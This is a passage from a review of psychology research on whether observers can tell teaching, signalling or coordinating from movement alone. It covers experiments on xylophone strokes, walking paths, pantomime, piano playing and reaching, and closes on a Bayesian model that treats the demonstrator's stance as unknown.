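The players lifted the mallet higher in all three situations, including when the partner already knew the melody. The increase was about the same for a student as for a partner who didn't know the melody. McEllin suggests that a higher stroke may help a student see how a melody divides into parts and help a partner predict when the next note will come. McEllin and colleagues conclude that no feature of the movement was unique to teaching.

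### What this means for a detector

This result limits what a learner can infer from a large movement, however accurately the learner measures it. Suppose a learner thinks a xylophone player is equally likely to be playing alone, teaching or keeping time with a partner, and suppose high strokes are twice as common in each of the last two cases as in the first. After seeing a high stroke, the learner should assign a probability of 1/5 to playing alone and 2/5 to each of the others. The learner now has more reason to think the player has someone else in mind, but the stroke doesn't help distinguish teaching from keeping time.

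Speed could in principle distinguish teaching from keeping time, since players reliably slowed down on the way to the key only when they had to keep time. But an observer would have to recognize teaching by the absence of slowing, and teachers may have slowed down too. The result for their speed only just fell short of statistical significance (p = .06), and McEllin warns that 12 pairs may have been too few to detect a change.

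A detector would work better if it combined the movement with facts about the situation, such as whether anyone is watching, whether the watcher already knows the task, and whether the watcher has to act at the same moment. Knowing how the person moves when alone would also help. The experimenters had recordings of this for every xylophone player, but someone meeting a demonstrator for the first time has nothing to compare against.

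Speed may not change in the same direction for every task, either. *Understanding how movement signals shape early social coordination and learning* (Sacheli, Dockendorff and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how adults move when they teach infants and when they coordinate with other adults. In one study it cites, parents teaching infants moved faster when shaking an object to make it rattle but slower when turning on a light switch, so a rule that slow movements indicate teaching would misclassify the rattle shaking.

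Sacheli and colleagues propose that variation between repetitions is a better way to distinguish teaching from coordinating. People who are coordinating tend to repeat a movement more consistently so that a partner can predict it, whereas teachers may vary their movements to hold a learner's attention. The evidence that teachers do this is limited. In one study, caregivers varied their movements more while an infant showed no sign of learning an action, and less once the infant could do it. In another, infants paid more attention to varied movements, but the experimenters had chosen the variation, so the result is weak evidence of what teachers do by themselves. If the pattern holds, a learner would have to watch several repetitions to use it and allow for teachers varying their movements less as their pupils improve.

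## What makes a movement look communicative

The size and speed of a movement are weak clues to whether someone is teaching, but people can often tell that an unfamiliar gesture is meant to communicate. *Movement as a message* (Royka, Aboody and Jara-Ettinger, 2018) gives the example of a person raising an open hand with the palm facing inward, which means "thank you" in some cultures. An observer who doesn't know this will probably still suspect that the gesture means something.

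Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating through Acting*, distinguish two theories of how observers judge whether a movement is communicative. In the parallel theory, practical and communicative intentions compete, so a movement looks more communicative the less it looks like an attempt to change the physical world. In the envelope theory, the communicative intention contains a practical one, and observers have to recognize both. For example, when a driver takes a phone call while music is playing and mimes turning a knob, her passenger understands that she wants the volume down by recognizing that the movement represents turning a knob.

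### Movements with no practical purpose

*People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* (Royka, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides the main evidence for the parallel theory. Royka and colleagues propose that people expect a communicative movement to show as quickly as possible that the person has no world-directed goal. Movements do this best when people hardly ever make them for practical reasons, a property Royka and colleagues call rarity. A thumbs-up is rare in this sense, however often people give one, because nobody needs that hand position to pick something up or open a door.

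Rarity is a narrower criterion than inefficiency, because people often move inefficiently for ordinary reasons. A person may walk farther than necessary after taking a wrong turn, to run a second errand or to avoid an obstacle that the observer can't see. Repetition can make almost any movement rare. One quick turn of the head might get hair out of someone's eyes, but a person who keeps turning it from side to side is probably saying no.

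Royka and colleagues first tested the idea with 30 people, who watched 23 short videos of a dot moving around a green screen. The dot represented an anthropologist on a remote island, who was sometimes working and sometimes walking in a pattern to send a message to a helicopter. The viewers rated how likely it was that the anthropologist was communicating, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). As a rough measure of rarity, Royka and colleagues calculated how much of the walking was unnecessary:

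rarity = 1 − (shortest distance from start to end ÷ distance walked)

A straight walk scores 0, a walk twice as long as necessary scores 0.5, and a walk that ends where it began scores 1. This score correlated with the average ratings at 0.80, and at 0.87 when another 30 people repeated the experiment.

Viewers rated some round trips higher than others, though the score treats them all alike. In their 2018 report of the original experiment, Royka and colleagues noted that anthropologists who retraced their steps got higher ratings than those who came back by a different route. Another experiment tested repetition directly. It used seven short paths, each in three versions of equal total distance: one way, there and back, and there and back twice. Ratings rose by about 1.4 points per repetition, and by about the same amount in a replication. The second repetition also raised ratings, and it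 is the cleaner test because the first brings the dot back to its starting point, which raises the rarity score by itself.

### Adding up the possible goals

A zigzag toward a tree and a walk back and forth can be equally inefficient, although only the zigzag makes sense as an attempt to get somewhere. To capture this difference, Royka and colleagues built a model that considers every place the walker might be heading:

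P(W | a) is proportional to the sum, over all goals g, of P(a | g) × P(g | W) × P(W)

Here W means that the walker has some world-directed goal, and a is the path. For each possible goal, the model takes the probability that someone heading there would take this path and weights it by how likely that goal is. It then adds the results. A path gets a low total only if no goal explains it well.

For example, a walker is halfway along a park path with a gate at each end, and an observer starts with even odds that the walker is communicating. A walker heading for a gate is equally likely to have either one as the destination, and steps toward it 95 percent of the time. A communicating walker is equally likely to step either way at any point. Royka, Heuser and Schouwstra (2024) make a similar assumption about communicators in *Emblems and Improvised Gestures are Structured to Guide their Own Detection*.

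After one step, the probability of a world-directed goal is still 50 percent, because each kind of walker was equally likely to take it. After four steps in the same direction, it is 87 percent. But suppose the walker goes forward, back, forward and back. Whichever gate is the goal, two of those steps are toward it and two are away from it, so a walker with a world-directed goal would take them with a probability of 0.95² × 0.05², or about 0.0023. A communicating walker would take them with a probability of 1/16, or 0.0625. The probability of a world-directed goal therefore falls to 0.0023 ÷ (0.0023 + 0.0625), or about 3.5 percent.

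The full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings in the island experiment, so it did no better overall than the simpler score. It underestimated the ratings for paths that retraced themselves, which quickly rule out a practical goal, and overestimated them for paths that meandered toward one part of the island, which look practical at first. Royka and colleagues conclude that it matters how quickly a path rules out a practical goal, as their theory predicts. Leaving out these two kinds of path raised the correlation to 0.90, but some improvement was to be expected because they chose the paths that the model had predicted worst.

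Context matters as well as the path's shape. In one experiment, 30 people saw 12 paths twice, once on open ground and once with lakes close on both sides. The lakes gave the anthropologist an ordinary reason to take a winding route. The average rating was 4.64 on open ground and 2.99 between lakes, and a replication found a similar difference (4.92 and 3.06). The lakes lowered ratings most for the most roundabout paths. People were therefore judging whether the route had an ordinary explanation, not just how complicated it looked.

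### Whether the movements just look strange

Viewers might call a movement communicative because they can't think of any other reason for it. Royka and colleagues tested this by showing the 23 island paths to people who hadn't been told about a helicopter. These people suggested what the anthropologist might be doing and rated how hard that was. If viewers were choosing "communicating" by default, explanations should have been much harder to find for rarer paths. The correlation with difficulty was only 0.10 in the first group and 0.38 in the replication. A regression showed no reliable effect in either group, but the confidence interval for 0.38 excluded zero, so difficulty may have had some influence.

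Other experiments used videos in which a woman stirring a bowl paused to make another movement, such as wiping her hands or moving her hair. The videos showed her only from the mouth down, so viewers couldn't use eye contact as a clue. She made each of six movements in four ways: normally, three times, in a place where it served no purpose, and three times in such a place.

Sixty people rated these videos. Half saw an actor who deliberately avoided the sharp stops and starts typical of gestures. The other half saw an actor who didn't know the study was about communication. Displacing a movement raised its rating by about 1.6 points with either actor. Repeating a movement raised its rating by 0.8 points with the first actor and 1.3 with the second.

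Royka and colleagues then asked 30 people how weird the movements looked. The displaced movements looked much more communicative than their weirdness would explain. The difference was smaller for repeated movements, so weirdness may partly explain why they looked communicative. Another 60 people rated how familiar the movements were as gestures. All four versions averaged between 2.67 and 2.78 out of 7, so people weren't simply reminded of gestures they already knew.

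Participants in the rating experiments were told that about half of the movements were communicative. The 2018 paper explains that nearly all the island paths were inefficient, so without this instruction viewers could reasonably have rated all of them as communicative. The ratings therefore show which movements people pick out when they expect messages, but are weaker evidence of how readily people suspect a message when nobody has mentioned one.

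An experiment with open-ended answers comes closer to that situation. Royka and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States what the woman was doing, without telling them that she might be communicating, although they had seen an example in which a different actor pointed at something. More than a third of their answers described neither a communicative nor a world-directed goal. Among the rest, 81 percent of the answers about displaced and repeated movements were communicative, compared with 7 percent of those about normal movements.

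### Comparisons between Bolivia and the United States

Royka and colleagues also worked with the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, and with residents of San Borja, the nearest market town. Participants saw two videos, one of the normal movement and one of a displaced or repeated version, and chose the one in which they thought the woman was communicating. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

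| Participants | Chose the displaced movement | Chose the repeated movement |
|---|---|---|
| 40 US undergraduates | 84% | 91% |
| 40 San Borja residents | 61% | 76% |
| 120 Tsimane' (actor who avoided sharp stops) | 56% | 63% |
| 60 Tsimane' (actor who moved naturally) | 58% | 61% |

All of these results were reliably above chance, although the Tsimane' percentages were only slightly above it. Royka and colleagues suggest that the tendency may be universal and appear more strongly in people who are used to experiments. They also warn that the groups may have understood the task differently, which would make effect sizes hard to compare. They excluded the answers of another 58 Tsimane' participants, so the results describe people who could follow the procedure.

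An indirect question produced larger effects. Participants watched the woman and judged whether someone else was in the room with her. When she made a displaced and repeated movement, US participants thought someone else was there 95 percent of the time, and Tsimane' participants 79 percent of the time. Both groups usually thought she was alone when her movements were normal. Royka and colleagues excluded 26 Tsimane' and five US participants who gave the same answer to every video.

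Everyday gestures fit the pattern too. The 2024 paper describes a collection of 271 conventional gestures from 30 countries. Five coders rated, from 0 to 10, how uncommon each movement would be if it were not a gesture. About 96 percent of the gestures scored above 5, and about half of those involved repetition. The coders may have found it hard to ignore the meaning of gestures they knew, which would inflate the scores.

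Only 12 of the gestures looked like ordinary actions, and five of those resembled scratching. Several of the 12 are ways to communicate secretly about someone nearby. For example, scratching under one eye can mean that another person is stealing. The gesture is useful because anyone who isn't meant to understand it will see only a scratch.

### Recognizing the action inside the signal

Gong and colleagues tested the envelope theory with pantomime, in which people imitate an action to convey something. They filmed an actress making 30 movements, such as drinking from a mug or twisting a puzzle cube. She made each movement the same way in three videos. In one she held the object, in another it lay untouched on the table within her reach, and in the third it was absent.

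Each of the 30 undergraduates in the analysis saw every action once, with ten actions in each setting. They rated each one-second clip from 1 to 7 for how communicative it was, then described what the woman was doing. A language model trained on hand-coded answers classified whether each description showed that the student had recognized the action.

| Object | Average communicative rating | Recognized the intended action |
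|---|---|---|
| In her hand | 4.23 | 98% |
| Within reach | 5.29 | 85% |
| Absent | 3.87 | 42% |

The parallel theory implies that the clips with no object should have the highest ratings, because a woman who twists the air above an empty table isn't changing anything in the physical world and has no object nearby she could be trying to use. Instead, those clips had the lowest ratings, slightly below the clips where she really used the object.

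Gong and colleagues explain the result by saying viewers need two pieces of information. The cube on the table helps them recognize the twisting, and her empty hands show that she isn't really doing it. When the object was on the table or absent, actions that more people recognized also tended to look more communicative. When she held the object, almost everyone recognized every action, so recognition could not explain the differences in ratings.

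### How far the theories conflict

Ratings were higher for objects within reach than for objects in hand, which fits both theories. Royka and colleagues (2022) discuss people who reach toward an object and stop before touching it, so that the movement resembles an ordinary action but clearly isn't one. The parallel theory cannot easily explain the low ratings for the empty table.

Gong's results are especially hard to reconcile with those from the bowl videos. Viewers of the bowl videos thought a hand-wiping movement that served no purpose looked more communicative than real wiping, but Gong's viewers thought drinking from a mug that wasn't there looked less communicative than real drinking.

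The instructions may explain part of this difference. Royka and colleagues told their participants that the woman came from a remote island and used unfamiliar gestures, so they had no reason to expect to understand her. Gong and colleagues didn't define "communicative", so some of their participants may have rated how well a clip conveyed a message instead of how likely it was that the woman meant to convey one. A mime that most viewers couldn't identify would then get a low rating even if everyone could see that she was trying to communicate. Asking viewers whether somebody else was in the room would help separate these possibilities.

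Even if the result holds up under other instructions, it applies only to pantomime. All 30 of Gong's movements were actions with objects, which fail as messages if nobody recognizes the action. A thumbs-up doesn't imitate anything, so observers have no action to recognize. The 2018 paper limited the parallel theory to gestures like this, which don't resemble what they mean, and accepted that resemblance could help observers recognize other gestures. Gong and colleagues also keep part of the parallel theory, since they think a pantomime looks most communicative when people recognize its practical goal and see that the person is pursuing it badly.

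### When the person has both goals

Teaching creates a problem for the parallel theory even without pantomime. *Praxis, demonstration and pantomime* distinguishes demonstration, in which an instructor performs the action, from pantomime, in which the instructor only makes the characteristic movements. Someone who teaches hammering by demonstration has both a world-directed goal, driving in the nail, and a communicative goal, teaching the learner.

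Royka and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the two kinds of goal as mutually exclusive, although the goals often aren't. They point out that a person could be moving a hammer up and down, hammering a nail and showing somebody how to use a hammer, all at the same time. These describe one action at different levels. They suggest that rare or repeated movements might lead an observer to prefer the description that involves showing, even though the others remain true.

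An observer who has to choose one goal can misread the walker between the two gates. Suppose the walker steps forward, back, forward and back to get the observer's attention, then takes eight steps straight to a gate. After the first four steps, the observer gives a world-directed goal a probability of 3.5 percent. The next step doesn't change this, because the walker is back in the middle and could be heading for either gate. Each later step toward the same gate raises the probability, and by the end it is 75 percent. The observer now thinks the walker was probably just going to the gate and made a couple of mistakes on the way, when in fact the walker was also trying to communicate.

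To recognize teaching, an observer has to consider that a person may have both a practical goal and a goal of teaching, and ask whether the practical goal explains everything the person did. For example, the goal of driving in a nail explains most of an instructor's hammering, but it may not explain why the instructor holds the hammer still in front of an apprentice before each blow. That pause is evidence of teaching, even if the instructor also drives in the nail.

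Gong's experiment doesn't show how people would judge this instructor, because the actress moved exactly the same way with and without the object and had no reason to slow down or exaggerate for a learner. The envelope theory suggests that recognizing the hammering should help observers tell that the instructor is teaching, because they need to know what the instructor is doing before they can notice anything odd about it.

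An unexplained part of a movement can also have other causes. People sometimes exaggerate a reach to make their practical goal clearer to a partner. Others simply like to move that way, which could also explain what looks like a lesson. Royka and colleagues cite earlier work in which participants watched someone make rare or repeated movements with no plausible practical or communicative goal. The participants concluded that the person just wanted to make the movements, as a dancer might. In their own follow-up, Royka and colleagues found that participants could again infer a communicative goal when the person moving had an observer.

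### Surprising steps on the way to a goal

In *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication*, Buidze, Sommer and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which two players started from the same square of a grid. The sender knew both players' destinations, while the receiver knew only the sender's. The sender had to reach their own destination by a route that also showed the receiver where to go. A correct guess by the receiver earned both players ten points, minus one for each step the sender had taken.

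Buidze and colleagues propose that players begin with shared expectations about ordinary movement, and that senders communicate by violating them. In their model, people think a moving token is most likely to continue forward, less likely to turn, and least likely to go back. They also expect the sender to move closer to the sender's own destination. The surprise of a step is the negative logarithm of its probability. In base 2, a step with a probability of 70 percent has a surprise of about 0.5, and one with a probability of 5 percent has a surprise of about 4.3. The simulated sender makes surprising moves to mark the receiver's destination, then takes the shortest route to its own.

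The model produced messages much like those of real senders in two groups of 29 and 31 pairs. The senders mostly used three kinds of message.

| Message | Share of messages in each group | Receiver found the right square |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the direct route to visit the receiver's square, then continue | 64% and 55% | 87% and 88% |
| Step back and forth between the receiver's square and the next one | 21% and 27% | 63% and 76% |
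| Pass through the receiver's square without marking it | 15% and 18% | 42% and 29% |

The detour succeeded partly because senders used it in easier rounds. If the receiver's square was off the direct route, the sender had to step aside to visit it, which made the square stand out. Senders used the other two kinds of message, stepping back and forth and walking straight through, more often when the square lay on the direct route, so comparing those two is fairer. Stepping back and forth worked much better. The receivers' pupils also widened more at steps that were more surprising according to the model, and their brain activity changed in an area associated with violated expectations.

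These results show that one route can both serve a practical goal and carry a message. But the receivers already knew that the route contained a message and only had to work out which square it marked. An apprentice watching someone hammer may not know that the person is teaching.

### Signaling without taking a longer route

A person can sometimes signal without acting inefficiently. *Guiding Inference* (Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger, 2023) describes a hypothetical employee whose boss has just criticized them for slacking off. The employee needs to go to the copy room and can take either of two hallways. One also leads to the break room, so the employee takes the other, and the boss can see at once that the employee is going to work.

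To test whether people signal this way, Royka and colleagues had 80 people move a token across small grids to one of three fruits. Some only had to reach their fruit. Others knew that future participants would watch their route one step at a time and try to guess the fruit as early as possible. Every grid had a shortest route that revealed the target sooner than other equally short routes.

People who were signaling took no more steps than people who weren't. Of the 640 routes, 604 were as short as possible, and the exceptions looked like mistakes. But the signalers chose different short routes from the other group. In a model of an observer who infers goals from steps, the signalers' routes made the correct fruit more probable early on than the other group's did, and the difference shrank as both groups approached the fruit. Signaling therefore doesn't require inefficiency, although an inefficient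 route may be the only option when every efficient one is ambiguous.

Another 41 people watched 24 of the routes and rated whether each player had been signaling. A route's average rating had a correlation of 0.65 with the share of its uses that were by signalers. The raters could recognize signaling to this extent even though all the routes were efficient. Rarity in the sense of the 2022 paper would not have helped them, since someone who only wanted the fruit could easily have taken any of these routes.

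The walker who crosses the grass to show a learner that it is allowed is in the same position as the employee. The grass and the pavement are equally good routes, so crossing the grass informs the learner but takes no extra effort, and it looks just like an ordinary walk home. If the walker also wants the learner to recognize the lesson, Royka and colleagues suggest that an inefficient movement or eye contact may be more important. Other signalers would prefer that their purpose go unnoticed. For example, someone walking quickly behind a stranger at night might cross the road early so that the stranger doesn't worry about being followed.

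The observers in the fruit game knew that some players were signaling. Royka and colleagues leave open whether people would suspect signaling without knowing this, and whether they might start to after seeing the same person choose the clearest route in many different situations.

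## Telling teaching from performance by movement alone

An observer who hears no explanation and can't see a demonstrator's eyes or surroundings has only the movement to go on. Experiments on whether that is enough measure cue use and accuracy, which are easy to confuse. Cue use is how much a feature such as slowness makes observers more likely to answer "teaching". Accuracy is the share of answers that match what the demonstrator was doing.

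People can follow a cue consistently and still be wrong almost half the time. Suppose a viewer watches 200 silent clips of cooks, half of whom are teaching, and answers "teaching" whenever the cook's hands move slowly and "not teaching" otherwise. If 55 of the 100 teachers and 45 of the 100 other cooks move slowly, the viewer is right about 55 cooks in each group, or 55 percent of the time.

The chance level is the accuracy someone could expect without looking at the movement. It is 50 percent here because half of the cooks are teaching. If only 20 of the 200 were teaching, a viewer who always answered "not teaching" would be right 90 percent of the time.

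Response bias is a general leaning toward one answer, and it can make a viewer seem good at recognizing teachers. A viewer who answers "teaching" for 80 of the 100 teachers and for 70 of the 100 other cooks is again only 55 percent accurate overall.

### What makes a mallet stroke look like teaching

In *Identifying others’ informative intentions from movement kinematics*, McEllin, Sebanz and Knoblich (2018) used animations of xylophone playing to study how observers use movement cues. They ran seven experiments with 20 observers each, described in full in McEllin's doctoral thesis. The observers saw a green dot, representing the head of a mallet, move across a row of ten keys.

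To make the animations, McEllin averaged the strokes of people who had played alone and joined them into 20 sequences of six strokes. McEllin then made the strokes 25 percent higher, 25 percent lower or left their height unchanged, and varied their duration by the same percentages. This gave nine versions of each sequence, or 180 animations. The observers thought they were watching recordings of real players.

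In Experiment 1b, observers decided whether each player was alone or teaching a student. They answered "teaching" more often when the strokes were higher (partial eta squared = 0.51). Duration had a smaller effect (0.21), which came mainly from observers' reluctance to answer "teaching" when the strokes were quick. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in answers associated with one cue, after excluding the variation due to the others.

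McEllin suspected that height had masked the effect of timing, so later experiments kept the height constant and stretched the sequences to as much as twice their original length. They also varied how much of each stroke the mallet spent rising or falling. The table combines the results of all seven experiments.

| Observers chose between | Higher strokes | Slower playing overall | Longer rise | Longer fall |
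|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone or with a partner | Favored "partner" | Favored "partner", but only in the stretched sequences | Favored "partner" | Favored "partner" |
| Alone or teaching | Favored "teaching" | Favored "teaching" | No reliable effect | No reliable effect overall |
| Teaching or with a partner | Favored "partner", weakly | No reliable effect | Favored "partner", but only when overall speed was constant | Favored "partner" |

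Only some of these judgments matched how the real players had moved. Observers had reason to take a long fall as a sign of a partner. But they also took higher strokes as a sign of a partner rather than a student, and slow playing as a sign of teaching, and the players' movements supported neither rule.

None of these results measure accuracy. McEllin's software generated the artificial strokes, so nobody was teaching or playing alone, and McEllin acknowledges that the answers were neither right nor wrong. When McEllin and colleagues conclude that people can "discriminate" teaching from playing alone, they mean that people sort movements by height and timing, not that they sort them correctly.

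The observers also seemed slightly biased toward answering "teaching" and "partner", even though McEllin had told them that half the players were alone. McEllin suggests that people readily see social relations in very simple displays. A general bias can't explain why higher strokes received more "teaching" answers than lower ones, but it would lead observers to mistake some other performances for teaching.

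### Judging real people at a table

Measuring accuracy requires recordings of people whose situation the experimenters know. Trujillo and colleagues had such recordings from their study of everyday tasks, in which half of the people believed the woman watching them was learning their actions.

Trujillo and colleagues showed 80 of the 2,480 clips to 20 new people and asked whether the person in each clip was acting for themselves or for the viewer. The answer "for you" counted as correct if the person in the clip had believed that the woman was learning their actions. This is close to asking whether the person was teaching, but a viewer could also answer "for you" because the person seemed to be greeting them or showing off.

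With faces visible, viewers were right 61 percent of the time. They were about as accurate with real actions (59 percent) as with gestures that imitated them (62 percent). Their answers depended heavily on how long the person looked into the camera. Once Trujillo and colleagues took gaze into account, the height, speed and other measured features of the movement did not help predict the answers.

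Another 20 people then saw the same clips with the faces blurred, and accuracy fell to 52.5 percent. This was reliably above chance, but amounts to two more correct answers in 80 clips than guessing would give. Accuracy was again almost identical for actions and gestures. For gestures, viewers were more likely to answer "for you" when the hands went higher. For real actions, the measured features had no clear effect on the answers. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that the people in the clips may have turned objects toward the camera, which the researchers didn't measure.

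With faces visible, viewers answered "for you" for 57 percent of the clips from the group with a learner and 33 percent of the other clips. If one person in ten were acting for a learner, an answer of "for you" would raise the probability that a given person was doing so from 10 to 16 percent. With faces blurred, the same answer would raise it to about 11 percent.

Randomly chosen clips would probably have been harder to judge. Trujillo and colleagues ranked the clips by how typical each clip's gaze and movement were of its group, and chose the most typical first. They also took one action and one gesture from every person, so the set wasn't limited to extreme cases, but it still favored clips in which the groups differed.

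On the other hand, the scoring may have been unfair to the viewers. Some people in the group with a learner may have ignored her and simply poured the water. A viewer who correctly saw that such a person was acting for themselves would have been marked wrong.

The low accuracy may be compatible with evidence that people can recognize communicative gestures from movement alone. *The Multilingual CID-5*, which presents a set of animations for testing how people perceive communication, reviews research in which observers saw only points of light at a person's joints. It concludes that these points are enough for people to classify an action as communicative. That research concerns gestures made to communicate with another person, whereas someone who teaches by pouring a real glass of water also has an ordinary reason to pour it.

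### Lessons and concerts

Pianists provide a closer comparison between teaching and performing because they play for an audience in both. Tominaga, Knoblich and Sebanz (2022), in *Expert pianists make specific exaggerations for teaching*, asked pianists to play short pieces as if teaching a technique to students or as if giving a concert. The technique was either articulation (how smoothly or sharply the notes follow one another) or dynamics (the contrast between loud and soft). On average, the pianists played more slowly or exaggerated the technique when they meant to teach it.

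In *What makes musicians infer teaching intentions?* (2022), the same researchers played some of the recordings to musicians with at least six years of training. The listeners couldn't see the pianist. They read the sheet music as they listened, then said whether the pianist had been teaching. There were 20 listeners for a piece based on simple scales and 20 for an excerpt from a sonatina. *The Sound of Teaching Music* (Tominaga, 2023) reports how often they were right.

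| Piece | Technique | Correct answers | Reliably above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scales | Articulation | 50.2% | No |
| Scales | Dynamics | 55.2% | Yes |
| Sonatina | Articulation | 52.4% | No |
| Sonatina | Dynamics | 53.3% | No |

With the two techniques combined, accuracy was 52.7 percent for the scales and 52.8 percent for the sonatina. Both results were reliably above chance. A listener who heard all 72 sonatina recordings would have given, on average, two more correct answers than someone who guessed.

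The listeners' answers did follow a pattern, though. For the scales, they tended to answer "teaching" when the pianist played slowly, held legato notes longer, cut staccato notes shorter or made a larger contrast between loud and soft. In the recordings that featured articulation, the share of listeners who answered "teaching" correlated at 0.77 with slowness. A model based on tempo and three other features of the playing explained about 65 percent of the variation in that share. Yet the listeners were right about these same recordings only 50.2 percent of the time.

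This is the clearest case of people using cues consistently without gaining any accuracy from them. The most likely explanation is that slow, exaggerated playing was almost as common in the concert recordings listeners heard as in the teaching ones. Tominaga and colleagues picked the recordings at random from each group, so the set included teachers who didn't exaggerate. Tominaga notes that the pianists varied greatly and suggests that some found it hard to imagine themselves in a lesson. If so, they might have given stronger cues with a real student in the room.

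The music also limited what listeners could infer. In the sonatina, tempo, longer smooth notes and shorter sharp notes no longer predicted "teaching" answers for articulation. Tominaga suggests that listeners accept a wider range of playing as ordinary expression when a piece is more complex. Most of the sharp notes in the excerpt were also repetitions of a single note, which a pianist could hardly play any other way. Loudness remained a useful sign to listeners, perhaps because a pianist can vary it more freely.

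The recordings gave listeners slightly different information from what a student gets in a lesson. The listeners heard each recording once, played by one of several pianists they didn't know. A student can also watch the pianist's hands, hear the same phrase several times and compare it with how the teacher usually plays.

### Whether the movement contains the answer

Accuracy may be low because the movements of teachers and other people are too similar for anyone to tell apart, or because observers miss the differences. In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016) tested both explanations for a simpler judgment, whether a person reaching for a bottle intends to pour from it or drink from it. They recorded 512 reaches by 17 people.

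Cavallo and colleagues trained a statistical classifier to distinguish reaching to pour from reaching to drink, using 16 measurements of the hand and arm. It assigned 92.3 percent of the movements left out of training to the right intention, so the movements differed with the intention. The classifier had the advantage of learning from examples labeled with the correct intention.

People did much worse. Cavallo and colleagues stopped each video as the fingers touched the bottle, then asked viewers what the person intended and how confident they were in their answer. They scored the answers by the area under a curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment. This score can be read as the probability that a viewer leans more toward "pour" for a random pouring reach than for a random drinking one.

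For the 100 reaches most typical of their intention, 18 viewers averaged 0.608, which was reliably above chance. Another 17 viewers saw 256 reaches, including those 100. They averaged 0.531 on the full set, which was not reliably above chance, and answered correctly 51.9 percent of the time.

Even so, the viewers did use the movement. Cavallo and colleagues built a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the measurements, to predict viewers' answers, and found that viewers tended to answer "pour" when the wrist was low and "drink" when it was high. The tree predicted fairly well which of the 256 videos viewers would get right. The researchers then chose 100 new reaches for which the tree predicted the best results, and another 17 viewers judged these correctly 67.7 percent of the time.

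People using the same habits of judgment thus had almost no accuracy on a broad set of movements but useful accuracy on a favorable set. This is good evidence that people can read some intentions from movement. But 68 percent accuracy on selected reaches is weak evidence of how well people would judge any reach they happened to see.

In *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics* (2021), Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius tested whether people can tell intentions from movement in a more everyday scene. Their videos showed four actors from across a table, picking up one of four cups either to drink from it or to put it somewhere else. Hats hid the actors' eyes. Thirty people watched each actor grasp the cup and then guessed what would happen next. Their median accuracy was 50.8 percent. Seeing the rest of the action after each guess didn't help them improve over the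 64 videos.

The evidence that this first group did better than chance was very weak, so Rutkowska and colleagues repeated the task online with 50 people, telling them to attend to the arm and hand. Average accuracy was 46.9 percent. Rutkowska and colleagues interpret this as strong evidence that people can't tell these intentions apart from the movement. But the average was more than three standard errors below 50 percent, which is hard to explain by guessing alone. Viewers may have shared a rule that was wrong for these actors.

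Unlike Cavallo and colleagues, Rutkowska and colleagues didn't measure the movements. They acknowledge that their videos may not have contained enough information for any viewer to succeed. Their result is evidence against relying on movement in everyday scenes, but it can't show whether the movements lacked the information or the viewers missed it.

Both experiments concern physical goals. Teaching may be harder to recognize, because a person can teach while moving normally, whereas reaching to pour has to differ somewhat from reaching to drink, since pouring places demands on the arm that drinking doesn't. But teaching may also be easier to recognize, because a teacher wants the learner to notice something and can exaggerate on purpose.

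### Acting for another person

Experiments in which someone moves an object for a partner come closer to teaching. In *Individual differences in reading social intentions from motor deviants*, Lewkowicz, Quesque and colleagues (2015) filmed an actor moving a small wooden peg to the middle of a table, where either the actor or a partner would make the next move. The clips showed only the actor's arm, and 25 observers correctly judged whether the peg was for the actor or the partner 65.7 percent of the time.

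This accuracy is much higher than for blurred faces or piano recordings, but the conditions were favorable. All 30 clips showed the same actor, so observers could compare each movement with the others and learn what was normal for that person. They had also just played the game themselves. The actor made the two kinds of movement in separate blocks, so a general change of pace between blocks could also have helped observers tell them apart.

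Timing provided much of the information. The actor took 702 milliseconds to start moving when the peg was for the partner, compared with 616 when it wasn't, and then reached more slowly. In a second experiment, Lewkowicz and colleagues edited the clips to remove these differences and found that observers had relied on both. In daily life, an observer can often see how long a movement lasts but rarely has a starting signal from which to measure the delay before it.

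Observers also differed widely in this task. Lewkowicz and colleagues measured social skills by asking people to name mental states from photographs of eyes, and those with better scores tended to judge the movements more accurately. A few people could therefore judge movements well even when average accuracy is close to chance.

In a doctoral thesis, Arcuri (2025) compared grasping an object to pass it to someone with grasping it to put it down. People who meant to pass the object moved more slowly and precisely, and observers found their movements easier to predict. The position of the hand on the object was an important clue. That clue may be more useful for recognizing a handover than a lesson, because someone passing a cup has a practical reason to leave room for another person's hand, while a teacher who keeps hold of the cup does not.

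### How gaze and movement work together

Blurring faces hides gaze from the viewer, but gaze and movement may already have influenced each other when the person moved. Gigliotti, Ott and colleagues (2024), in *The contribution of eye gaze and movement kinematics*, studied this with pairs of people facing each other. One person moved a dummy glass, intending either to fill it or to have the partner fill it. The partner had to act only when they recognized that they were meant to fill the glass. In some trials, a screen hid the partner's eyes.

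People changed their movements more when they wanted the partner to fill the glass, but these changes were smaller when they couldn't see the partner's eyes. The partners also became worse at recognizing when to act, perhaps because the movements were less distinctive, because there was no eye contact, or both.

Trujillo and colleagues suggested that people might exaggerate their movements more if they knew that nobody could see where they were looking. Gigliotti's result suggests otherwise, but it isn't a direct test, because the screen hid the watcher's eyes rather than the mover's. The people in Trujillo's clips thought their faces were visible and could glance at the camera to signal that they were acting for someone. To find out how much movement alone can convey, an experimenter would also have to record teachers who knew that a learner could see only their hands.

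## Treating the demonstrator's stance as unknown

Movement alone is weak evidence of whether someone is teaching, so a learner who decides this before interpreting the behavior will often be wrong. The learner can instead assign a probability to each stance and use the same behavior to infer both what the demonstrator wants and whether they are teaching. Stance is then a latent variable, a quantity the learner can't observe and has to infer. For example, Ho and colleagues write in *Communication in Action* that an observer might wonder both where someone thinks the cookies are and whether that person is trying to show where they are.

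### Inferring both at once

The learner applies Bayes' rule to pairs, each made up of one reward function and one stance:

P(reward, stance | action) is proportional to P(action | reward, stance) × P(reward) × P(stance)

The result is the joint posterior, which gives every pair a probability after the action. A learner who only needs to know the reward adds up the pairs that share it:

P(reward | action) = P(reward, literal | action) + P(reward, pedagogic | action)

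This is a mixture model, because it treats behavior as coming from one of several processes, each with some probability.

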